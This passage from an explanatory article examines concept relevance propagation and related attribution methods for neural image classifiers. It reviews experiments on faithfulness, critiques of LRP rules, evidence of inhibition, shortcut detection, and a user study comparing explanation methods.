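Filters in the first layer were mostly specific to a single cell type. Their matches included the GATA2 motif for endoderm, which forms the gut, and the TP73 motif for the outer skin. Filters in the middle layers were often shared by several related cell types. The wider pattern also agreed with known biology. For example, SOX motifs were typical of neural cells. The network was not given any information about motifs during training, so this agreement is evidence that many of the filters detect real regulatory patterns.

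The statistical guarantee covers only the selection of filters, not the maps or the motif names, and reporting the closest match can make an uncertain match look definite. The maps use the flat rule in the first layer, which spreads relevance equally over the 21 bases each filter spans. Finer detail therefore has to come from overlapping spans and from the recurring sequences themselves.

The researchers had also designed the network with LRP in mind. They avoided max-pooling and a large fully connected layer at the end because these would interfere with relevance conservation, and they left out batch normalization after finding that it distorted the scores. The results are therefore better evidence that the method works on models designed for it than that it works on genomic networks in general.

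### Examples that people can't read

Reference examples explain a channel only if someone can recognize what the examples have in common. Physicians have names for the parts of a heartbeat, and biologists have databases of motifs. Where no such knowledge exists, CRP can still calculate a channel's relevance and locate it in the input, but the channel's concept remains unnamed. This limits CRP's use for scientific discovery, an application Achtibat and colleagues suggest, because a pattern that is new to science won't be in any database.

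The model matters as well as the data. In the founding paper, Achtibat and colleagues write that concepts seemed clearer to them in more accurate networks, and clearer in VGG-style networks than in ResNets. They recommend starting with the higher layers, where channels tend to be more specialized, and working downwards, but warn that the number of layers, channels and interactions can quickly make manual analysis infeasible.

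## What does concept relevance measure, and is it faithful?

In the small network from the first section, a channel's relevance equals the amount by which the output falls when that channel is removed. For example, $h_1$ has a relevance of 6, and removing it lowers the output from 10 to 4. In other networks, the two quantities can differ greatly. To see what relevance measures in general, it helps to define it separately from the backward pass that calculates it.

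### Relevance as a share of walks

Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, build their definition on walks. A walk is a route through the network that visits one unit in each layer. In the small network, four walks have relevance:

| Walk | LRP relevance | Share of the output |
|---|---|---|
| x1 → h1 → y | 4 | 0.4 |
| x2 → h1 → y | 2 | 0.2 |
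| x2 → h2 → y | 1 | 0.1 |
| x3 → h2 → y | 3 | 0.3 |

If $n^{(l)}$ is the unit that a walk visits in layer *l*, the relevance of the walk is

$$R(n^{(0)}, \ldots, n^{(L)}) = R(n^{(L)}) \prod_{l=1}^{L} R(n^{(l-1)} \mid n^{(l)})$$

The first factor is the output's share of the starting relevance, which is 1 if there is only one output. Each later factor is the fraction of a unit's relevance that LRP passes to the next unit down. The second walk in the table has a share of 1 × 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2. The shares of all walks add up to 1, and the relevance of any set of walks is the sum of their shares.

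Xiong and colleagues then borrow three terms from probability. The joint relevance of several units in different layers is the total for the walks that pass through all of them. The marginal relevance of one unit is the total for every walk that passes through it. Conditional relevance is the ratio of the two:

$$R(a \mid b) = \frac{R(a, b)}{R(b)}$$

If $R(b)$ is zero, the conditional relevance is defined as zero. For $x_2$ and $h_1$, the joint relevance is 0.2, and the marginals are 0.3 for $x_2$ and 0.6 for $h_1$. The relevance of $x_2$ given $h_1$ is $0.2/0.6 = 1/3$, so a third of the relevance through $h_1$ came from $x_2$. The relevance of $h_1$ given $x_2$ is $0.2/0.3 = 2/3$, so two thirds of the relevance on $x_2$ came through $h_1$.

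Despite its name, a concept-conditional map contains joint relevance. The CRP map for $h_1$ is (4, 2, 0), or (0.4, 0.2, 0) as shares of the output. A conditional map in the sense of Xiong and colleagues would be (0.67, 0.33, 0). The two look the same if the software scales the colours to each map's largest value. However, the joint map adds up to 0.6, the contribution of $h_1$ to the prediction, while a conditional map adds up to 1 for every channel, however unimportant. Only joint maps give the ordinary attribution map when summed over channels.

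Other quantities from earlier sections also fit this scheme. An ordinary LRP map gives the joint relevance of each pixel and the chosen class. RelMax ranks images by the joint relevance of a channel and a class, and a CRP map gives the joint relevance of a pixel, a channel and a class. A condition set with channels in two layers adds another unit to the list.

Relevance can be negative, which limits the comparison with probability. A joint relevance can be larger than the marginal if other walks have negative relevance, whereas a joint probability is never larger than the marginal. In the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 2x_2)$ from the section on reference examples, with inputs (3, 1), the plain LRP rule assigns 300% of the output to $x_1$ and −200% to $x_2$. Reading a channel's relevance as a share of the prediction, such as 60%, is natural only when the layer has little negative relevance.

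### Scores from different layers

The shares also address a problem with biases. With a bias of 1, $h_1$ had a relevance of 8 at its own layer but only 6 at the inputs, because the bias absorbed the rest. Xiong and colleagues leave out the bias and divide each unit's relevance among its inputs in fractions that always add up to 1. The share of $h_1$ is then 8/12, or two thirds, at both layers. The drawback is that the relevance assigned to $x_1$ and $x_2$ includes the bias's contribution.

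Some LRP rules cause a larger distortion because they create relevance. To demonstrate this, Xiong and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time, on sequences of 100 steps. All steps were identical except step 80, which determined the correct label. The network was right every time, so a good explanation should single out step 80. They used a rule that increases the total relevance by half at each step backwards, which multiplies it by about 3,300 over 20 steps. Relevance exploded in the early steps without normalization, but step 80 had the highest relevance when normalization was used.

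They chose the rule to make the problem visible. Most common LRP rules already roughly conserve relevance, and for a VGG-16 network with those rules, normalization mostly just changes the scale. Normalization also gives each layer the same total, but a channel with 5% of the relevance in a low layer may still affect the output more or less than one with 5% in a high layer.

### Pairs of channels in VGG-16

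Joint relevance makes it possible to ask how much of a prediction passed through a channel in one layer and then a channel in the next. Xiong and colleagues compared it with ablation. If $f$ is the class score and $f_{\setminus S}$ is the score after removing the units in *S*, the joint contribution of two sets of units is

$$C = f - f_{\setminus S_1} - f_{\setminus S_2} + f_{\setminus S_1, S_2}$$

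The last term corrects for double counting. In the small network, the output is 10. It falls to 7 without $x_2$, to 4 without $h_1$, and to 3 without both. The joint contribution is 10 − 7 − 4 + 3 = 2, which matches the joint relevance of 2.

They ran the test on 100 random ImageNet photographs with a pretrained VGG-16 network, and on a small network with two hidden layers that recognizes handwritten digits. For VGG-16, they used pairs of channels and also pairs of clusters, which group positions in a layer that have similar activations. The table gives the correlation between each score and the joint contribution:

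| Score | Digits, pairs | Digits, triples | VGG-16, channels | VGG-16, clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint relevance | 0.947 | 0.447 | 0.528 | 0.399 |
| Sum of the separate relevances | 0.457 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.332 |
| Effect of removing the whole set | 0.196 | 0.008 | 0.043 | 0.344 |
| Sum of activations | 0.151 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.162 |

Joint relevance did best in every column, by a wide margin for channels. But the other scores don't measure interactions. Removing two channels can have a large effect because one of them is important, even if neither feeds the other. The near-zero values therefore show that adding up separate scores is a poor way to find pairs that work together, not that ordinary LRP is unfaithful.

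The absolute values are more informative about faithfulness. A correlation of 0.528 means that joint relevance accounts for about 28% of the variation in the measured effects. In the digit network, the correlation fell from 0.947 for pairs of hidden units to 0.447 when the researchers added an input pixel to each pair. The joint relevance of each such triple is the same kind of quantity as one pixel in a CRP map with two conditions. Montavon and Müller co-wrote both this paper and the one that introduced LRP, so the result is not independent of LRP's developers.

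A user who reads a composition graph by picking the most relevant channel and then its main contributor is doing a greedy search. Xiong and colleagues point out that such a search often misses the pair of channels with the highest joint relevance. Suppose channel A has a relevance of 5, split equally between two lower channels, and channel B has a relevance of 4, all from a single lower channel. The greedy search starts with A and finds a pair with a joint relevance of 2.5, while the pair that includes B has 4.

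### One unit and several scores

Ablation and relevance agreed in the small network, but they can disagree when a later ReLU switches off. The unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 2x_2)$ with inputs (3, 1) has an output of 1. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are channels, here is what different methods assign to them:

| Score | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LRP rule | 3 | −2 |
| Activation times gradient | 3 | −2 |
| Integrated gradients, starting from (0, 0) | 3 | −2 |
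| LRP gamma rule, γ = 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| LRP with positive contributions only | 1 | 0 |
| Fall in output when the channel is set to zero | 1 | −2 |
| Rise in output when the channel is added to (0, 0) | 3 | 0 |

Channel $x_1$ has a relevance of 3 under the plain rule, but setting it to zero lowers the output by only 1. The relevance describes contributions to the pre-activation, where $x_1$ adds 3 and $x_2$ subtracts 2. Without $x_1$, the pre-activation would be −2, but the ReLU would set the output to zero. For $x_2$, the relevance of −2 matches the effect of removing it, which raises the output from 1 to 3.

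The first two rows match because the plain LRP rule in a ReLU network equals activation times gradient. With that rule, a user could get a CRP map by masking the gradient at the chosen layer, backpropagating it to the input, and multiplying the result by the input. Any numerical advantage of LRP over this simpler method must come from its other rules.

Integrated gradients depends on the baseline, the point where the path begins. On the path from (0, 0) to (3, 1), the unit is active throughout, so the gradient is constant and the scores match plain LRP. If the path begins at (0, 1), so that only $x_1$ is missing, the unit is active for only the last third and $x_1$ gets 1, as under ablation. Conductance uses integrated gradients for internal channels, so it also requires a choice of baseline.

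Ablation measures a real causal effect, but only that of setting a channel to zero, which may put the network in a state that no real image produces. Its scores don't divide up the prediction. In this example they add up to −1, although the output is 1. Computing them also takes a new forward pass for each channel.

Ablating one channel at a time can also miss channels that substitute for each other. With inputs (1, 1), the output $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$ stays at 1 if either channel is removed but falls to 0 if both are. Single ablations therefore give each channel a score of zero. Activation times gradient does too, because the ReLU is inactive. Integrated gradients from (0, 0) gives each channel 0.5, which is arguably the most sensible answer.

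All the LRP rows in the table conserve relevance, with totals of 1, but their scores for $x_1$ range from 1 to 3. Conservation therefore can't determine which score predicts the effect of an intervention. For a real network, finding out requires making the intervention and measuring its effect.

### Removing channels in order of relevance

Achtibat and colleagues tested CRP's channel scores this way in the paper that introduced the method. For each of 250 random ImageNet photographs, they ranked the channels in a layer of VGG-16 by relevance and set them to zero one after another, starting with the most relevant. After each step, they measured the network's confidence relative to its original value. They then repeated the test starting with the least relevant channel. The test covered only predictions with an original probability above 50%.

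In the last convolutional layer, which has 512 channels, a few removals were enough to ruin the predictions:

| Threshold | Channels that account for this share of relevance | Channels whose removal cuts confidence by this much |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 58 | 14 |
| 90% | 74 | 16 |
| 95% | 100 | 20 |

In the opposite order, the network's average confidence stayed above 15% of its original value until only four channels were left. Achtibat and colleagues estimate that about 300 of the 512 channels play no part in an average prediction. They conclude that a person can understand a prediction, or at least get a good overview of it, from a small fraction of the channels.

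The ranking clearly reflects something about what the network computes, since a random order would be very unlikely to produce such a difference between the two directions. It is less certain that the 20 channels are enough to understand a prediction. Removing them may break a prediction that also depends on 80 others. A modest loss of evidence can also sharply lower a class's probability. If a class has a score of 12 and its only rival has 9, its probability is 95%. If its score drops by a third, to 8, its probability falls to 27%.

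The opposite order starts by removing the channels that counted against the class. This usually raises confidence, as Achtibat and colleagues note, so the few remaining channels look more sufficient than they may have been in the intact network.

In the two lower layers tested, removing the most relevant channels first reduced confidence more slowly, and removing the least relevant first reduced it earlier. A proposed explanation is that many classes share simple features, such as edges, and that some of these features can replace one another. This is a reason not to treat equal shares of relevance in different layers as equally important.

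A further test used a ResNet34 network, whose shortcut connections let information skip layers. On average, one layer received 52% of the relevance and another only 0.6%. Removing channels from the high-relevance layer strongly reduced confidence, while removing every channel from the low-relevance layer left average confidence above 80%. The test compared only two layers, but the result agrees with the relevance scores, and dividing relevance equally between the layers would have been misleading here.

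None of these tests compared relevance with another way of ranking channels, so they can't show that a user needs LRP. Activation times gradient, or even activation alone, might have given the same 20 channels. The L-CRP experiments did include such comparisons, and relevance did better than activation but not always better than gradients. Both sets of tests come from the group that developed CRP.

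### Rules that lose the later layers

A more fundamental objection concerns LRP rules that pass on only positive contributions. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) shows that under such a rule, the layers near the output can lose almost all influence on the attribution map. That would be a serious fault, since those layers determine which class the network predicts.

The argument treats each step of the backward pass as multiplication by a matrix. If a rule uses only positive contributions, no entry in the matrix is negative, and each unit's relevance becomes a weighted average over the units below. Repeated averaging removes differences. Suppose unit A passes 70% of its relevance to the first unit below and 30% to the second, while unit B passes on 40% and 60%, and every layer works the same way:

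| Layers crossed | Starting from A | Starting from B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70%, 30% | 40%, 60% |
| 2 | 61%, 39% | 52%, 48% |
| 4 | 57.5%, 42.5% | 56.7%, 43.3% |

After relevance has propagated through four layers, its starting point hardly affects the result. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, a product of non-negative matrices approaches a rank-1 matrix as it gets longer. Multiplying any vector by a rank-1 matrix gives the same pattern, apart from its size and sign. Attribution maps usually scale their colours, so the later layers have almost no effect on what the map shows.

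Sixt and colleagues measured this effect by replacing the relevance at a chosen layer with random numbers, continuing the backward pass, and checking how similar the results were for different random numbers. They used 200 images and three networks, including VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Of the methods with modified backward rules, only DeepLIFT, which measures changes from a reference input, avoided the problem. In VGG-16, the positive-only LRP rule gave nearly identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph. A common rule that weights positive contributions twice as much as negative ones also converged.

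The plain LRP rule doesn't have this fault, because its negative contributions preserve the differences. But its maps are often noisy, which is one reason people use the other rules.

The objection matters for CRP because Achtibat and colleagues use the positive-only rule in most convolutional layers and the epsilon rule in fully connected ones. It is weaker for the channel scores in VGG-16's last convolutional layer. Relevance reaches those channels through three fully connected layers, where the epsilon rule keeps negative contributions, so the scores can still depend on the class. Some of the button channels discussed earlier had negative relevance, which supports this. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so the negative relevance must have come from the weights of later layers.

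However, the backward pass from those channels to the pixels crosses 13 convolutional layers with rules that never produce a negative share. Maps for two channels that are active at the same position may therefore look more alike than the features those channels detect. Relevance can spread only within a unit's receptive field, so convergence is slower in convolutional layers than in fully connected ones, as Sixt and colleagues acknowledge. The argument therefore casts more doubt on the fine detail of a concept-conditional map than on the ranking of channels in a high layer of VGG-16. A ResNet has only one fully connected layer, so the argument applies more strongly to its middle layers, including the one used for the Northern Flicker concept atlas.

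### What randomizing a network can test

A related objection comes from a test that Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018. They replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output, and compared the attribution maps from before and after. Random weights make the network's predictions useless, so a map that stays the same can hardly explain the original predictions. According to Sixt and colleagues, the 2018 study reported a failure only for guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative gradients. Sixt and colleagues found in their own experiments that several LRP rules also failed.

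Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, reply that the check is a poor way to rank methods. Several of them, including Binder, Montavon, Müller and Samek, co-wrote the original LRP paper.

One argument concerns the comparison of the maps. The usual measure, structural similarity, contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

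where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps in a small patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, and $C_2$ is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated random noise have a covariance near zero, so their similarity is near zero too. A method that ignored the network and returned fresh noise each time would pass the check with an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may explain why gradient methods do well.

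Another argument is that randomizing the upper layers leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't either, whether their weights are trained or random, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank in both cases. Binder and colleagues kept the lower layers of VGG-16 and randomized the rest with five different seeds. Areas such as the lake and grass remained irrelevant, while the outlines of objects remained relevant. Channels with large activations also tend to keep a strong influence on the output when random weights replace the trained ones.

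Shortcut connections can make the change even smaller. In a ResNet-34, randomizing one late layer left the 1,000 class scores strongly correlated with the originals, because much of the information bypassed that layer. If the outputs barely change, a faithful explanation shouldn't change much either.

Binder and colleagues also compared the randomization check with a faithfulness test, in which they replaced parts of an image with a blurred copy and measured the effect on the prediction. Several LRP variants and guided backpropagation clearly outperformed plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients in this test, the reverse of their order in the randomization check.

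These arguments are convincing against using the randomization check to rank methods, but they don't refute Sixt and colleagues' argument about non-negative matrices, which requires neither random weights nor a similarity measure. If a cat and a dog get the same map in an intact, trained network, that is evidence of a fault whether or not the check is valid. Binder and colleagues themselves accept that a good explanation should depend on the model's parameters.

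Success in the blurring test does not show that a map is specific to the predicted class either. Many ImageNet photographs have one main object, and a map that marked this object for every class would probably do well because the test concerns only the predicted class. Guided backpropagation does well even though its map stays the same when the last layer is randomized, which is consistent with this explanation. A stricter test would use images with two objects and check whether the map changes with the class.

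*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes instead that such maps represent the input information a model uses, not a score for each input. If that is right, a map could still usefully show what information a channel picked up, but percentages of relevance at the pixels would mean much less than conservation seems to imply.

### Concepts that count by being absent

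Even a perfectly faithful account of the channels active in an image can omit part of the reason for a prediction. For example, the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 2x_2)$ from earlier outputs 3 for inputs (3, 0), and every LRP rule gives all the relevance to $x_1$ and none to $x_2$. But if $x_2$ had been 1, the output would have been only 1. The absence of $x_2$ was part of the reason for the high output, but a score that multiplies the activation of $x_2$ by another number can't reflect that, because the activation is zero.

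*What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of evidence in image classifiers. It defines a neuron as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an otherwise unchanged input lowers the neuron's activation. A network can do this with just a negative weight from a unit that detects the concept and a positive signal from elsewhere, such as another feature or a bias.

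Ordinary attribution tends to miss evidence against a class because people usually apply it to images of that class. To explain "Irish setter", a user normally starts from the score for that class on a photograph of an Irish setter. The network may count another breed's snout as evidence against the class, but that snout is generally not in the photograph, so it can't receive negative relevance. More photographs of Irish setters won't help, since they lack it too.

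Hesse and colleagues therefore calculate the attribution for a class on images of other classes, which they call non-target attribution. For example, the spaniel's snout in a photograph of a spaniel may have negative relevance for the class "Irish setter", which suggests that its absence supports the prediction on photographs of setters. In the example above, this corresponds to changing the inputs from (3, 0) to (3, 1), where the plain rule gives $x_2$ a relevance of −2. Hesse and colleagues also look for the image patches that activate a channel least, measuring activation before the ReLU so that negative values are kept.

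They tried this on a hand-built motion detector and then on a tiny trained network that detects whether an image contains a green pixel. One of the trained network's two outputs learned to respond when there was no green pixel. For this output, integrated gradients marked only the red and blue pixels on images without green, because those pixels supplied the positive signal. On images with a green pixel, that pixel received a negative attribution. The connection from the green channel had a negative weight, which confirmed the explanation.

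To see whether large networks do the same, the researchers took the 100 images that most activated each channel or neuron in the last layer before the classifier. They pasted a patch of 48 × 48 pixels into a random corner and measured the average activation:

| Network | No patch | Random patch | Most activating patch | Least activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 3.88 | 0.94 |
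| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.24 |

In VGG19, the least activating patches reduced activation by 68%, compared with 10% for random patches, so an odd-looking corner doesn't explain the drop. The effect was smaller in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, where even the most activating patches slightly lowered average activation.

This is good evidence that inhibition is common, because the intervention changes the image and doesn't depend on an attribution method. The function of inhibition in the networks is less certain. In ResNet-50, channels important for one class often responded negatively to features of similar classes. For example, Leonberger features suppressed a channel important for border collies. This would help distinguish similar breeds, but the researchers identified the pattern by visual inspection and illustrate it with three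 channels.

A final experiment shows why the omission can matter in practice. Hesse and colleagues added a colourful patch to every harmless skin lesion in a training set and to none of the malignant ones. A network trained on these images can learn that a patch means "harmless", but also that no patch means "malignant". One known remedy penalizes the network during training if the attribution for the correct class falls on the patch. The researchers added a second penalty for the other class, so that the patch could count neither for "harmless" nor against "malignant". They then tested the networks on images without patches, and on images with the pattern reversed:

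| Training | Accuracy without patches | Harmless, no patch | Malignant, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 51% | 4% | 0% |
| Penalty for the correct class | 77% | 66% | 17% |
| Penalties for both classes | 81% | 74% | 43% |

The second penalty raised accuracy on images without patches to 81%, the same as for a network trained on images that never had any. Hesse and colleagues conclude that it removed the bias, but the last column suggests that the patch still had a strong influence. The network trained with this penalty recognized 88% of malignant lesions without a patch but only 43% with one. The penalty reduced the bias considerably, but it also roughly doubled the computation needed for training.

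These experiments did not use CRP, but the same idea applies to it. The user can start a CRP backward pass from any class on any image and look for channels with negative relevance. Reversing the RelMax ranking, as suggested earlier, would supply reference examples. As Hesse and colleagues caution, a negative value in a noisy attribution doesn't prove inhibition, so the user would still need to add or remove the concept and measure the output.

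The search could fail, though, depending on the LRP rule. With inputs (3, 1), the positive-only rule gives $x_2$ a relevance of 0 where the plain rule gives −2. CRP with its usual composite can therefore detect when channels count against a class in the fully connected layers of VGG-16, but not when one convolutional channel inhibits another. Detecting that inhibition would require a rule that also keeps negative contributions in the convolutional layers.

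## Does CRP help people find and correct a model's shortcuts?

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in a dataset for an incidental reason, such as a watermark that appears on many photographs of one class. A network that relies on a shortcut can score well on test images from the same source and fail on images from elsewhere. Researchers also call shortcuts "Clever Hans" features, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. The watermark on cartons and the plasters in pictures of skin, both mentioned earlier, are shortcuts. CRP might help people notice shortcuts, recognize what they are and find out how many classes they affect.

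### A watermark on a photograph of a safe

Achtibat and colleagues traced one shortcut from a suspicious attribution map to a list of affected classes. A VGG-16 network with batch normalization, trained on ImageNet, labelled a photograph "safe". The ordinary attribution map highlighted a horizontal band across the middle of the picture, which contained a watermark. The researchers added up the relevance within that band for each channel in the tenth of the network's 13 convolutional layers. The channels with the highest totals included 203, 361, 483 and 454. Their ActMax examples suggested white strokes of any kind, while their RelMax examples suggested written characters.

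The ordinary map had already located the watermark. CRP's contribution was to identify the network's channels for lettering, so that the researchers could test them.

For the test, they set the 20 channels with the most relevance in the band to zero one after another, recording the network's confidence in its four leading classes at each step. The channels contributed to the prediction but did not decide it, and Achtibat and colleagues conclude that the network works correctly for safes without a watermark. A test on a single photograph is not enough to support that conclusion. Other channels may also have carried information about the watermark, as seems to have happened with redness in the melanoma audit. Painting out the watermark, or pasting it onto photographs of other objects, would have tested the conclusion more directly.

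An inverse search for channel 361 then found other classes with similar watermarks, including "whistle", "mop", "screw", "mosquito net" and "can opener". Concept-conditional maps for these classes confirmed that the channel's relevance came from the characters. The watermarks' thin white font is easy to overlook, which may explain why nobody removed the images when ImageNet was put together.

Channel 361 also has legitimate uses. Its relevance lies on the whiskers for the class "puma" and on the web itself for "spider web". Deleting the channel would remove part of the shortcut but could make the network worse at recognizing pumas and spider webs. Achtibat and colleagues therefore suggest a correction that applies only to the affected classes.

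The search doesn't show how many photographs of whistles have a watermark, or how far accuracy would fall without the watermarks. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) makes this criticism of the field in general, arguing that most analyses of shortcuts with attribution maps go image by image and lack a statistical test for the whole dataset. Its method divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by their attribution, and uses permutation tests to compare the rankings of three models.

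### Shortcuts that changed the prediction

The photograph labelled "swimming trunks" gave a different result from the safe. Achtibat and colleagues removed, one by one, the 20 channels with the most relevance on the man's skin. Confidence in "swimming trunks" fell quickly, which they take as proof of a shortcut.

But the two cases are hard to compare. The swimming trunks test used the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16, where removing a few leading channels ruins an average prediction anyway. The safe test used a lower layer in another version of the network. A quick drop shows that the removed channels matter, but calling them a shortcut also requires judging that bare skin is a bad reason to predict swimming trunks, when the two are at least related.

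An experiment with pictures of skin lesions provides better evidence. In a VGG-16 trained on the ISIC 2019 dataset, CRP pointed to channel 248 of the last convolutional layer, whose examples showed colourful plasters. Achtibat and colleagues then inserted a plaster into the network's activations without changing the image. They took the activations $Z_p$ from an image with a plaster and blended them into the activations $Z_m$ of an image without one:

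$$Z_m(\alpha) = Z_m + \alpha\, M \circ (Z_p - Z_m)$$

The mask *M* is 1 at the positions of the plaster and 0 elsewhere, so only the activations at the plaster's positions can change. At α = 0 they stay the same, and at α = 1 the plaster's activations completely replace them.

They did this for 160 random images. As α increased, the average score for ordinary, harmless moles rose more than the score for any other class. They also did the reverse in 25 images with plasters, replacing the plaster's activations with average ones for plain skin, and the mole score fell. Either change could alter the predicted class. Since the researchers measured class scores directly, the result doesn't depend on relevance being faithful. The spliced activations may be unlike those of any real image, but this is less of a worry when inserting and removing the feature have opposite effects.

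Achtibat and colleagues also give an example from a network that classifies faces as male or female. The network correctly classified a photograph of a woman, but the ordinary map showed negative relevance around her yellow collar. The reference examples for the two channels responsible showed shirt collars, often with ties, so the network had apparently learned to count a shirt collar as evidence against "female". With only the ordinary map, a viewer might have blamed the colour. The explanation is plausible, and such a bias could affect people, but the researchers present it as a brief demonstration and did not test it by changing the collar.

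### A user study with a black border

In all these cases, the people looking for shortcuts had developed the method themselves. To test whether CRP helps others, Achtibat and colleagues ran a user study in September 2022. They recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each participant saw explanations from one of five methods, with 25 people per method.

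The researchers fine-tuned two VGG-16 networks on ImageNet photographs. For the first network, they added a black border nine pixels wide only to training images from 30 random classes, so the border helped to predict the label. For the second, they added it to every image, so it gave no information about the label. To check that the networks differed as intended, they cropped the border out of the images in the study. This lowered the first network's score for the class by 31.2% on average, and the second network's by 0.3%.

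Each participant saw 14 images with the border, seven for each network, together with the explanations. Participants judged whether the border had affected the prediction, then rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation on scales from 0 to 9.

The CRP group saw the four most relevant channels of the last convolutional layer, with a map, reference examples and a short text label for each. The other groups saw one attribution map per image, made with LRP, integrated gradients, GradCAM or SHAP. In this study, SHAP replaced patches of the image with grey in different combinations to estimate how much each patch contributed.

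| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRP with RelMax | 89.1% | 72.6% | 80.9% | 76.1% | 64.1% |
| GradCAM | 74.9% | 52.6% | 63.7% | 70.5% | 64.9% |
| SHAP | about 69% | about 48% | 58.3% | 74.2% | 67.7% |
| LRP | about 70% | about 44% | 56.6% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% | 51.7% | 77.0% | 70.7% |

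The first column is the true positive rate and the second is the true negative rate. The SHAP and LRP rates are approximate because they are calculated from the published accuracy *A* and F1 score *F* (which combines missed cases and false alarms). With equal numbers of affected and unaffected images, the true positive rate is $F(1-A)/(1-F)$, and the true negative rate is $2A$ minus the true positive rate. These formulas reproduce the published rates for the other three methods to within half a percentage point.

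Guessing would give 50%, so integrated gradients were practically useless for this task. CRP did better than every other method (all p < 0.0008), and it outperformed LRP, the method it extends, by more than 24 percentage points.

Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, since people who saw integrated gradients were the most confident and the least accurate. Participants rated CRP lowest for clarity, although its difference from GradCAM was well within the margin of error. Achtibat and colleagues suggest that the amount of information may have overwhelmed some people. A team that chose the explanation tool users found clearest could easily end up with LRP, whose users did only slightly better than chance.

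Participants made more mistakes when the network didn't use the border than when it did. With CRP, they said the border mattered in 27.4% of cases where it had no real effect. This would be a problem in an audit where most suspicions are unfounded. Suppose 10 of 100 suspected shortcuts are real. At these rates, people would correctly flag about 9 of them and wrongly flag about 25 others, so only about a quarter of the flagged cases would be real. Some of these errors may come from the maps. Achtibat and colleagues note that LRP and GradCAM occasionally put disproportionate relevance on the border for the network that didn't use it.

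### What the study leaves uncertain

The question named the border as a possible shortcut, so participants only had to check whether the explanation pointed to it. Someone auditing a real network has to think of a possible shortcut first. The study also tested only one shortcut, which was large, easy to see and always in the same place. CRP may do better or worse with, for instance, a blue tint, which has no edges and covers the whole picture.

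The text labels make it even harder to tell which part of the CRP explanation helped. The program MILAN proposed labels from the reference examples, and the researchers refined those they thought needed it. A label that mentioned a frame or an edge would nearly reveal the answer, and only the CRP group saw any text. A comparison group given LRP maps and text labels would have helped isolate the labels' effect.

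Achtibat and colleagues write that they chose 25 people per group so that the differences in accuracy would be significant. This is ordinary practice if they calculated the group size in advance from an expected effect, but if they added participants until the results were significant, the p-values are too low. Even then, chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap between CRP and GradCAM, which is about 3.6 times its standard error.

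The participants were crowd workers, many of them probably with no background in machine learning. Experts might benefit more from the reference examples, or might already do well with an ordinary map. Achtibat and colleagues suggest that future studies examine the effects of training and of prior knowledge of the shortcut. CRP's developers designed and ran the study themselves, although they published the code and images.

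### Other user studies

In *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues examined shortcuts that people don't know about. According to *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of user studies of attribution maps, they found that such maps help people detect shortcuts only under some conditions, and that concept-based explanations help more. This agrees with the ranking in the CRP study, but it concerns concept-based explanations in general.

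Attribution maps can also fail to help. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (2023) found no evidence that the maps helped people familiar with machine learning choose between models or predict how a model would respond to changed inputs. The sample was too small to rule out a slight benefit, and the study did not cover shortcuts or concept-based explanations.

An uninformative explanation may be worse than none. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,150 crowd workers learned to predict a classifier's decisions. During training, some saw explanations, some saw none, and a control group saw maps that marked eye-catching parts of the image and were unrelated to the classifier. The control group predicted the decisions less well than those who saw no explanation. The CRP study had no such control, so it can't show whether equally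 elaborate but uninformative maps and examples would have misled people.

Recent studies of concept-based explanations mostly set other tasks:

- *ConEx* (2026) showed 58 people an image with one concept highlighted and asked them to find the matching explanation among five candidates. They also described each concept in a word or two, which shows whether different people see the same thing in it.
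- *FaCT* (2025) collected 38 complete responses on whether concepts were interpretable. Some participants saw the top ten images for a concept with attribution maps, and others saw the same images without them.
- *VisionLogic* (2025) had people study 30 images with explanations and the model's decisions, then predict the model's decision on seven new images without any explanation.

None of these tasks tests whether people can find an unknown shortcut, because a person can recognize a concept without realizing that the network shouldn't be using it. But the designs would be useful for testing CRP. The comparison in *FaCT* separates the effect of the maps from that of the examples, and the test in *VisionLogic* shows whether people have learned something about the model that they can apply to new images.

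### From a suspicious channel to a changed network

Finding a shortcut is only useful if someone can do something about it. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *Reveal to Revise*, combine discovery and correction in a procedure that the user repeats until no further shortcut turns up:

1. **Reveal.** Look through the network's most relevant channels with CRP and RelMax, or cluster the LRP maps of many images with a method called SpRAy and inspect the unusual groups.
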